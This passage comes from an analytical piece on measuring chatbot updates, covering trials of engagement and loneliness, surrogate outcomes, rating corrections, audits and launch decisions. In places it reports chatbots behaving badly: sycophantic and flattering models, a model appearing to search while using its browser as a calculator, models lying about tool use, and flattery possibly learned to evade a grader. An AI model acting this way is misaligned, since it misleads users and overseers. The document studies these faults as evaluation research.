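The first analysis also reported that voice users were a little less lonely and dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time on ChatGPT. But the voice modes led people to talk for longer, so comparing only people with equal usage undoes some of the benefit of random assignment. The revised paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no significant effects of the assigned voice or topic. It still reported that people who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse.

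People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the engaging voice, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 4.35 with text. A company choosing by time spent would have picked the engaging voice, although the trial detected neither benefit nor harm to the people who used it. With about 330 people per mode, the trial could have missed a small harm.

### When enjoyment fades and attachment grows

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial that varied how much the chatbot behaved like a friend. The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to one of them for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

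In the first session, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the relationship-seeking versions and risen for the reserved ones. A one-week A/B test would have measured the gap when it was near its largest. Ratings of helpfulness differed little between the versions and stayed stable over the month.

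Attachment developed differently, with people's sadness when conversations ended rising by about 2 points a week on average, and slightly faster with the relationship-seeking versions. Much of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the end of the study. But people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also more interested in AI companionship afterwards, and their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who had talked to the reserved ones.

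Kirk and colleagues distinguish "liking" an experience from "wanting" to continue it. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more over the month while liking it less. They estimate that one additional person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a reserved one. This matters for usage data because return visits depend on wanting, so they can hold steady or even rise while people enjoy the product less.

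People enjoyed the moderately friendly versions most and became most attached to them, but they reacted against the most intense one. A company that tones down an overbearing model until users like it best could therefore end up with the version they become most attached to.

### Studies that last longer or compare use with no use

A month may be too short for dependence or isolation to develop. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. The direction of the link between chatbot use and loneliness depended on the questionnaire. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness later. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot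 use did not significantly predict later connection.

Another year-long study, *Living with AI Companions* (2026), looked at users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. It found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less interaction with other people. Neither study assigned people to use chatbots, so both results may reflect other changes in people's lives.

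Both studies lost most of their participants. Only 439 of the 1,182 Character.AI users completed the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. In Folk and Dunn's study, 979 of 2,149 people answered all four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). As with thumbs ratings, the people who stop answering may be the ones who were harmed or the ones who lost interest. The Character.AI study applied a statistical correction for dropout, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave.

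Randomised comparisons with people who don't use a chatbot give stronger evidence, but the existing ones are short and disagree. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 183 people for 21 days and found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. With two equal groups, a study that size would usually miss an effect smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations. An experiment from the research network CESifo tracked more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that chatbot conversations could make people feel better about the conversation but also leave them lonelier.

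Companies rarely have such a comparison group, because an A/B test compares two versions of the chatbot. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some versions used personal information from a survey or from earlier chats, and one had none. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and much less with the version. If daily use of any chatbot makes people less likely to confide in friends, a company can't discover this by testing its new model against its old one.

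### When an early measure can replace a later outcome

A surrogate is an early measure that a company uses in place of a later outcome, such as a thumbs up today in place of a solved problem next month. Finding that satisfied users have better outcomes isn't enough to show that satisfaction is a good surrogate.

The statistician Ross Prentice set out a stricter condition for medical trials in 1989. The treatment must affect the later outcome only through the surrogate. For a chatbot, this means that once the company knows whether a user was satisfied, knowing which version they used should tell it nothing more about how things turned out:

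P(good outcome | satisfied, new version) = P(good outcome | satisfied, old version)

The same must hold for dissatisfied users. In a hypothetical example, people ask a chatbot about a minor health problem, and the company checks a month later whether the problem has cleared up.

| | Satisfied users | Cleared up, if satisfied | Cleared up, if dissatisfied | Cleared up overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
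| Old version | 60% | 70% | 40% | 58% |
| New version | 80% | 60% | 25% | 53% |

Satisfaction rises by 20 points, and with both versions, satisfied users recover much more often than dissatisfied ones, yet fewer people recover overall. Using the old version's recovery rates, the company would have predicted that 64% would recover (80% × 70% + 20% × 40%). The prediction is wrong because satisfaction isn't the only way the update affects recovery. For example, the new version may be so reassuring that fewer people see a doctor, whether or not they liked the answer.

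This has happened in medicine. Patients with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, two of these drugs suppressed them, but 63 of the 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

A surrogate can also fail because something else causes both the early measure and the outcome. For example, healthy people may give higher ratings and recover faster. An update that raised their satisfaction would then not help them recover, even if it had no harmful side effects.

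Ibrahim and colleagues provide the closest real example for chatbots. In their longest experiment, they assigned 1,364 people in the United States to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt better and more understood than users of the neutral one, found the conversation more helpful, and were more inclined to follow the advice.

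Over the same three weeks, they were less satisfied with their social interactions with real people, scoring 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. A statistical analysis linked part of this difference to how closely the chatbot matched the people in their lives in making them feel understood. Feeling understood by the chatbot made the sessions pleasant, but it may also have made friends and family seem worse by comparison.

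The effect was small, and social satisfaction was an exploratory outcome, not a main one. The sycophantic and neutral groups spent about the same amount of time with others, and their general mood did not differ. The researchers also chose topics where uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship. So the study shows that session ratings and a later outcome can move in opposite directions, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

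It also shows that detecting this kind of harm need not require a large sample. A survey of about 400 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in social satisfaction. Even a million thumbs ratings would miss it, because users would rate the sycophantic version higher.

Past experiments are a better test of a surrogate than comparisons between users. If earlier updates that raised satisfaction also improved outcomes, and larger rises brought larger improvements, the surrogate has some support. But this evidence applies only to the kinds of update already tested, as was also true of Meta's prediction of love reactions. A new memory feature or a more flattering personality could affect users in ways that earlier updates did not.

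### Keeping some users on the old version

Instead of relying on a surrogate, a company can wait for the outcome by running a long-run holdback. It releases an update but keeps a small random group on the old version for months, then compares the two groups.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang, 2015) describes how Google measured slow effects. Showing more advertisements raises revenue at first, but if the advertisements are poor, people learn to ignore them. An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect with the learning. To separate them, Google showed two random groups different advertisements for a long period, then showed both groups the same ones. If one group still clicked less, the difference had to come from what its members had learned earlier.

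Another method tracked the learning as it happened. Google compared people who had been seeing a new set of advertisements for weeks with a fresh random group who saw them for only one day. Both groups saw the same advertisements, so differences in clicking reflected how long people had been seeing them. The results led Google to halve the number of search advertisements it showed on mobile phones. The researchers estimated that the change would eventually increase revenue, because people would be more attentive to the remaining advertisements.

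Chatbots are harder to study this way because companies replace the models so often. At the pace of OpenAI's GPT-4o updates, about one every ten weeks, a group held back for a year would be five versions behind. If its members were less lonely than other users, the company would know that the five updates together had done some harm, but not which one was responsible. It would also have to keep running an obsolete model and deny improvements to the people using it. Some of them would probably switch to a competitor, and the rest would no longer be a random group.

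Frequent model replacement does make one part of Google's method easier, because a company can look for lasting effects without keeping an old model in service. If it tests two versions for ten weeks and then moves both groups to the same new model, any difference that remains must come from the users' earlier experience, like the changed behaviour that Bing saw three months after a bad bug.

However, the company's logs only record what people do in the product. Google was interested in clicks on advertisements, which it recorded anyway. A chatbot company interested in loneliness or health has to ask users, and many won't answer. Phang and colleagues write that users should know about any experiment on their emotional wellbeing and opt in to it. That rule is reasonable, but volunteers may differ from other users, and the users most at risk may be the least likely to join.

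### Should a company overrule its users?

A company that discounts its users' approval is replacing their judgement with its own, often with less information. Someone who asks for encouragement before resigning may already have heard every objection from friends and family, which the company doesn't know. Companies also have their own interests, since a cautious answer may protect them from a lawsuit while leaving the user no better off.

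The outcomes that researchers choose also reflect value judgments. A lonely person might decide that a chatbot that listens well is worth a slight drop in satisfaction with other people, and it isn't obvious that a company should prevent that choice. *Who's in Charge?* accepts that the high ratings it reports could reflect a robust human desire to defer to others. It doesn't treat deference as harmful in itself, since people sensibly defer to doctors and teachers.

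Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) that what people approve of in the moment can differ from what they want on reflection, although people who trust ratings assume the two match. In their model of online media, a person has an impulsive side, which wants the next item, and a reflective side, which considers whether the time is well spent. The impulsive side can keep a session going long after the reflective side would have ended it.

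As a simplified example, suppose each of the first 10 minutes with a companion chatbot gives the user one unit of benefit, and each minute after that takes away 0.4 units through lost sleep or neglected work. A 15-minute session has a net benefit of 8 units. An update that makes the chatbot harder to leave doubles the session to 30 minutes but cuts the net benefit by three quarters, to 2 units. Beyond 35 minutes, the session does more harm than good, so a user who thinks ahead will delete the app.

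Kleinberg and colleagues show that engagement can climb steadily in this way until people suddenly quit. They also show that some changes raise both engagement and wellbeing, so a company can't assume that longer sessions are bad.

If people's preferences are inconsistent, a company that doesn't rely only on a thumbs up may be acting on the same user's later judgement. This fits the people who sent messages Claude had drafted and then wrote that they should have trusted their own intuition. The company therefore has a reason to ask users again later, but this doesn't justify deciding for itself what is good for them.

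Asking users later wouldn't settle every case. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs showed no regret, so they would probably still approve of those conversations a year later. A user's right to choose also doesn't justify ignoring harm to the sister who received the furious message, because she never chose to take the risk.

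## Correcting and combining the signals

A company can correct its ratings for the habits of the people who give them, but the corrected ratings only show how all its users would have rated the answers. Somebody has to check the answers to learn whether the ones users liked were accurate or good for them.

### Weighting the ratings

In the earlier example where disappointed users began rating half as often, positivity rose to 69% although bad answers had increased from 10% to 15%. Users gave a thumbs up to 0.85% of all answers and a thumbs down to 0.375%. If the company knew that users rate 1% of good answers and 2.5% of bad ones, it could recover the true shares by dividing by those chances:

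good answers = 0.85% ÷ 1% = 85%

bad answers = 0.375% ÷ 2.5% = 15%

This is called inverse probability weighting. Each thumbs up stands for 100 answers and each thumbs down for 40. But the company has to guess the chances, and the table shows the effect of wrong guesses.

| Assumed chance of rating a good answer | Assumed chance of rating a bad answer | Good answers | Bad answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
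| 1% | 2.5% (both correct) | 85% | 15% | 100% |
| 1% | 5% | 85% | 7.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.92% | 5% | 92.5% | 7.5% | 100% |
| 1.21% | 1.25% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

In the second row the company assumes that disappointed users still rate as often as before the update. The shares don't add up to 100%, so the company can tell that something is wrong. But the third and fourth rows both pass that check, and the third makes the update look like an improvement.

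The ratings alone can't show which row is right. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) works out what a company can conclude when the chance that a user rates an answer depends on the rating they would give. Without further assumptions, the possible range for the share of good answers is as wide as the share of answers with no rating. In this example, good answers could make up anywhere from 0.85% to 99.6% of the total.

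Weighted estimates become unstable when users are very unlikely to rate an answer. If speakers of one language rate only 0.05% of their bad answers, each thumbs down from them stands for 2,000 bad answers, and a few clicks can shift the overall estimate. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same instability in recommender systems. Capping the weights makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias.

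### Asking a random sample of users

A company can avoid some of the guesswork by asking for ratings in randomly chosen conversations. The ratings then no longer depend on which users notice the buttons or look for them. If everyone answered, the simple average would be a fair estimate of satisfaction.

However, many people won't answer. Suppose the company asks 10,000 users, of whom 1,500 are disappointed, and gets replies from 40% of the satisfied users and 25% of the disappointed ones. It receives 3,400 favourable ratings and 375 unfavourable ones, so only 9.9% of the replies are unfavourable. The company would conclude that nothing had changed after the update.

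Survey statisticians usually handle this by estimating each person's chance of responding from facts they know about everyone, such as age or region. *Machine learning methods for finite population parameter estimation in survey sampling* (2026) states that this requires answers to be "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of responding does not depend on the answer they would have given. A chatbot company could weight replies by language, subscription and type of task, but the weights would be wrong if, among English-speaking subscribers with coding questions, the disappointed ones were more likely to dismiss the request.

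The company can check for this by asking a random half of the users who didn't reply again, perhaps with a small reward. If the late replies are less favourable than the early ones, the people who never reply may be even less satisfied.

The conversations themselves also contain information about silent users. Suppose a language model reads each conversation and labels the user satisfied or dissatisfied. It labels 10% of the users who gave a thumbs up as dissatisfied, and 70% of those who gave a thumbs down. If it makes the same errors with users who gave no rating, and labels 19% of all users dissatisfied, then:

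dissatisfied users = (19% − 10%) ÷ (70% − 10%) = 15%

The model doesn't need to be accurate for this to work, but among users who feel the same way, its label must not depend on whether they gave a rating. Chen and colleagues tested a more general version on real customer-service dialogues with partly simulated data. The model's readings narrowed the range of possible averages by about 89%. Once the researchers accounted for the true rating, the readings added little or no information about who would give a rating.

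That condition may not hold for chatbots, because people who click thumbs down may also be the ones who complain in writing. If the model recognised only half of the silent dissatisfied users, it would label about 16% of all users dissatisfied. The formula would then give 10%, and the regression would again go undetected.

### Auditing a random sample of conversations

None of these methods can correct for users who sincerely approve of a wrong answer. Correcting for them requires trained reviewers to grade a random sample of conversations against a standard such as factual accuracy. Reviewers are expensive, so companies also use language models as graders, but these make mistakes too.

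Prediction-powered inference combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few careful measurements and a great many machine predictions. For a chatbot it could work like this:

1. A model grades 100,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds a serious error in 12.5% of them.
2. Reviewers grade another 1,000 random conversations without seeing the model's grades, and the model grades the same ones.
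3. In this audited sample, the reviewers find errors in 150 conversations and the model in 120. They agree on 100 of these, so the model raised 20 false alarms and missed 50 errors. Its error rate is 3 points too low.
4. The company adds those 3 points to the model's figure for the large set, which gives 15.5%.

As a formula:

estimate = average model grade in the large set − average of (model grade − reviewer grade) in the audited sample

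The 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ audited conversations + variance of the model's grades ÷ conversations in the large set)

Here the margin is ±1.6 points, compared with ±2.2 from the reviewers' grades alone. Without the model, the reviewers would have had to read about 1,800 conversations to get the same precision.

The benefit depends on how often the model and the reviewers disagree. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that for yes-or-no grades, the variance of the differences is the share of false alarms plus the share of misses, minus the square of the average error. In the example this is 2% + 5% − 0.09%, or about 6.9%. If the model and the reviewers disagreed on 20% of conversations, the margin would grow to about ±2.8 points, and the company would do better to ignore the model's grades. *PPI++* (2023) solves this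 by using the data to set how much weight those grades get.

The audited conversations must be a random sample, so a company can't save money by using thumbs ratings or submitted feedback in place of the reviewers' grades. The company should also audit each version in an A/B test separately, because a grader that favors confident writing could miss more errors in a new version that writes more confidently. A correction calculated from the old version would then be too small.

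The method treats reviewers' grades as correct, but reviewers make mistakes too. When OpenAI tested GPT-5, it had people check claims its automatic fact-checker had assessed, and the people and the fact-checker agreed 75% of the time. After inspecting the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the fact-checker tended to identify more real errors than the people. Correcting the fact-checker's grades to match the people's would have made the estimate worse. A company can reduce this problem by having a specialist settle a sample of the disagreements.

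Researchers have begun to use the method on live products. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts it to search rankings and validates it partly on a production A/B test. People graded single documents, but the measure concerned whole queries, so the method had to be adjusted for the difference. A chatbot company faces the same mismatch if its reviewers grade messages but it wants a figure for conversations.

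A random sample may contain too few rare faults to estimate their rate well, so it helps to sample suspicious conversations more heavily. If 0.2% of conversations contain a fault, 1,000 random ones will include about two. Suppose instead that a fast filter flags 2,000 of 100,000 conversations as suspicious, and reviewers read 500 of those and 500 of the other 98,000. Each flagged conversation they read then represents 4, and each unflagged one represents 196. If they find faults in 50 of the flagged conversations and none of the others, the estimate is 50 × 4 = 200 faulty conversations, or 0.2%.

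Inverse weighting is reliable here because the company set the chance of reading each conversation. The estimate is still fragile, since a single fault among the conversations that didn't look suspicious would almost double it. According to OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, OpenAI's LASER tool combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to select conversations worth evaluating.

### Measuring sycophancy in real use

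OpenAI reported a fall in sycophancy from its early A/B tests of GPT-5, which it measured by grading a random sample of answers. This is much better evidence than thumbs ratings because it doesn't depend on which users respond or what they enjoy. The sample also covers the questions people actually ask, which a fixed test set may not.

OpenAI described the online figures as preliminary and gave no sample sizes, margins of error or absolute rates in the system card, the document that reports a model's safety tests. The 69% fall among free users could mean that the share of sycophantic answers fell from 10% to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. OpenAI also didn't explain in the card how it graded the online sample.

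That last omission matters because OpenAI also scored answers for sycophancy during training and used the scores as a reward. If a similar grader produced the online figures, GPT-5 may partly have learned to avoid what that grader detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls less blatant flattery a large short-term improvement but warns that such training could eventually make flattery harder to notice. Human reviewers who had no part in designing the reward could check for this.

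Georgetown Law (2025) raised a similar objection to OpenAI's October 2025 figures on sensitive conversations, criticising the company for not describing in detail how it had identified problematic exchanges.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports absolute rates. It started from a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping only unique users left about 639,000 conversations, and in about 38,000 of these the user asked for personal guidance. An automatic grader assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly.

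It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations but about a third of the sycophantic ones. People asked for guidance in only about 6% of all conversations, so sycophantic guidance appeared in roughly one conversation in 185. A company looking only at average ratings would be unlikely to notice if it became 50% more common.

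To protect privacy, Anthropic checked the grader by hand only on a small number of conversations that users had shared as feedback. These users chose to share, so the grader's error rate on their conversations may not apply to other users' conversations. A prediction-powered correction would need permission from a random sample of users, and some of them would refuse.

Submitted feedback is better suited to building tests than to estimating how often problems occur. Anthropic gave newer models the beginnings of user-shared conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, to see whether the newer models would change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports testing models in a similar way on conversations that users had flagged for factual errors, checking both for any error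 and for the specific error the user had pointed out. Such tests can compare two models fairly if neither produced the original mistakes, but the error rates will be far higher than in ordinary use.

A company can also estimate a fault's frequency before release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer and having the candidate model write a new one. Automatic graders then check for 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, such as lying about the use of tools. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

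The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports that for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

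The method doesn't rely on users' approval, which makes it a useful complement to an A/B test. However, it simulates only one answer at a time, so it can't show how a user would react or what habits they would develop. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### When the signals disagree

Averaging several measures into one score can hide a regression. In the earlier example of training on approval, approval rose by 6.3 points and accuracy fell by 4. Their average rose by 1.15 points, so an update that made the chatbot less accurate would have passed. The disagreement between measures is more informative than their average, because each pattern of disagreement suggests different causes.

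| Pattern | Likely causes | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings up, audited accuracy down | More agreeable mistakes; disappointed users rating less | Have reviewers compare both versions on the same questions, including ones where the user is mistaken |
| Regenerations up, ratings flat | Worse answers for people who don't rate; more creative tasks; a more visible button | Grade a sample of regenerated answers from each version |
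| Written reports up, all averages flat | A severe fault in a small part of the traffic; publicity that encourages complaints | Group the reports by symptom and try to reproduce them |
| Ratings down, audited quality flat or up | Less flattery; slower answers; users attached to the old model | Compare response times, and ask a random sample of users for their reasons |

If ratings rise while audited accuracy falls, the company should normally trust the audit, especially if it has trained the model on ratings. But it should also check the audit, because reviewers who know which version they are reading may be harsher on the new one, and a change in the mix of questions can lower accuracy even if the model hasn't changed.

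A rise in regenerations with flat ratings is more ambiguous. In an A/B test where both groups have the same regenerate button and similar tasks, the model probably caused the rise, but users may just find the new answers more fun to play with. If users mostly return to the first answer, they were probably exploring.

Written reports deserve attention even when every average is flat, especially if several describe the same odd symptom, as happened with Anthropic's bugs in August 2025. A company can test whether publicity caused the reports by checking whether the specific ones began before the news coverage.

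The launch of GPT-5 resembles the last row. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes how strongly some users had bonded with the older models. OpenAI was reporting less sycophancy at the time. Those users had lost something they valued, so their complaints were sincere, but the complaints didn't show that the sycophancy figures were wrong.

Test results can also differ from the results of live experiments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August update, reports simulated conversations in which a difficult user discusses self-harm. The share of acceptable answers was 96.7% for the previous default model and 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant fall. However, OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments. It launched the model and promised to keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy.

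Both results could be right, because the simulated users were deliberately adversarial and few real conversations resemble theirs. But conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI gave no margin of error for the online result, so readers can't tell how large an increase the experiment could have missed. A non-inferiority test would have shown this. Failing that, reviewers could have audited more conversations about self-harm from both groups.

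### Who can stop a launch

When the numbers look good but experts object, the outcome depends on who has the authority to decide. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers could raise doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update but evidently couldn't stop it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticises the company for going ahead despite recognising problems. OpenAI has since promised that qualitative evidence can block a launch.

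Giving every tester a veto would block too many sound updates. If 20 testers each independently objected to 5% of sound updates, 64% of those updates would be vetoed.

A right to delay seems more workable. A tester who objects says what they expect to be wrong, and the company has a fixed time, such as a week, to test for it. For the GPT-4o update, a tester could have predicted that the new version would give in more often when a user challenged a correct answer. If nobody can think of a test, a named person who isn't responsible for growth decides and writes down the reasons. The company should also record how each objection turned out, to learn whose doubts to take most seriously.

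Some checks can already stop a model before any customer sees it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block wider use by its own staff. It did so in response to security risks, but a company may find it harder to hold back a popular model over its tone.

### False alarms and missed faults

Suppose that delaying a sound update costs D and releasing a faulty one costs M. A delay is worthwhile if the chance of a serious fault is greater than:

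D ÷ (D + M)

If a missed fault is ten times as bad as a needless delay, a company should delay whenever the chance of a fault exceeds 9%. In the invented numbers used earlier for OpenAI's decision, the testers' doubts raised the chance of serious sycophancy to 50%, so OpenAI should have delayed unless it thought a week's wait was as bad as the fault.

The harm from a regression varies a great deal. A company can quickly undo a clumsy change of tone, but a rollback won't recall a message that a user has already sent to someone else. Delaying an update also harms users, who go without better medical answers or a fix for an existing bug.

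False alarms will usually outnumber real ones because most updates are sound. Suppose 10 out of 200 updates are faulty, and an alarm detects 80% of the faulty ones but also goes off for 10% of the sound ones. It catches 8 faults and raises 19 false alarms. The alarm is still worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm (19 ÷ 8). But staff who see that 70% of alarms are false may start to ignore them, so each alarm should lead to a quick check, such as reading 50 conversations, before anyone delays the update.

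The case for fixed rules is that people under pressure to launch can explain away almost any bad result. A margin set before the experiment is harder to argue with, and outsiders can check whether the company kept to it. But a rule covers only what somebody thought to measure, and its threshold may rest on little evidence, as Meta's limit on win rates does. Staff can also learn to satisfy a rule without improving the product.

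Judgement can take account of a fault that nobody anticipated, as OpenAI's testers did. But it is inconsistent, and the people judging may have a financial interest in what they conclude.

Either a failed guardrail or a well-founded expert objection should be enough to pause a launch, but good numbers alone should not overrule an objection. Managers will sometimes need to override a pause, because rules and experts can both be wrong. If managers have to sign a written reason each time and review the result a few months later, the company can learn how often its overrides were mistakes.
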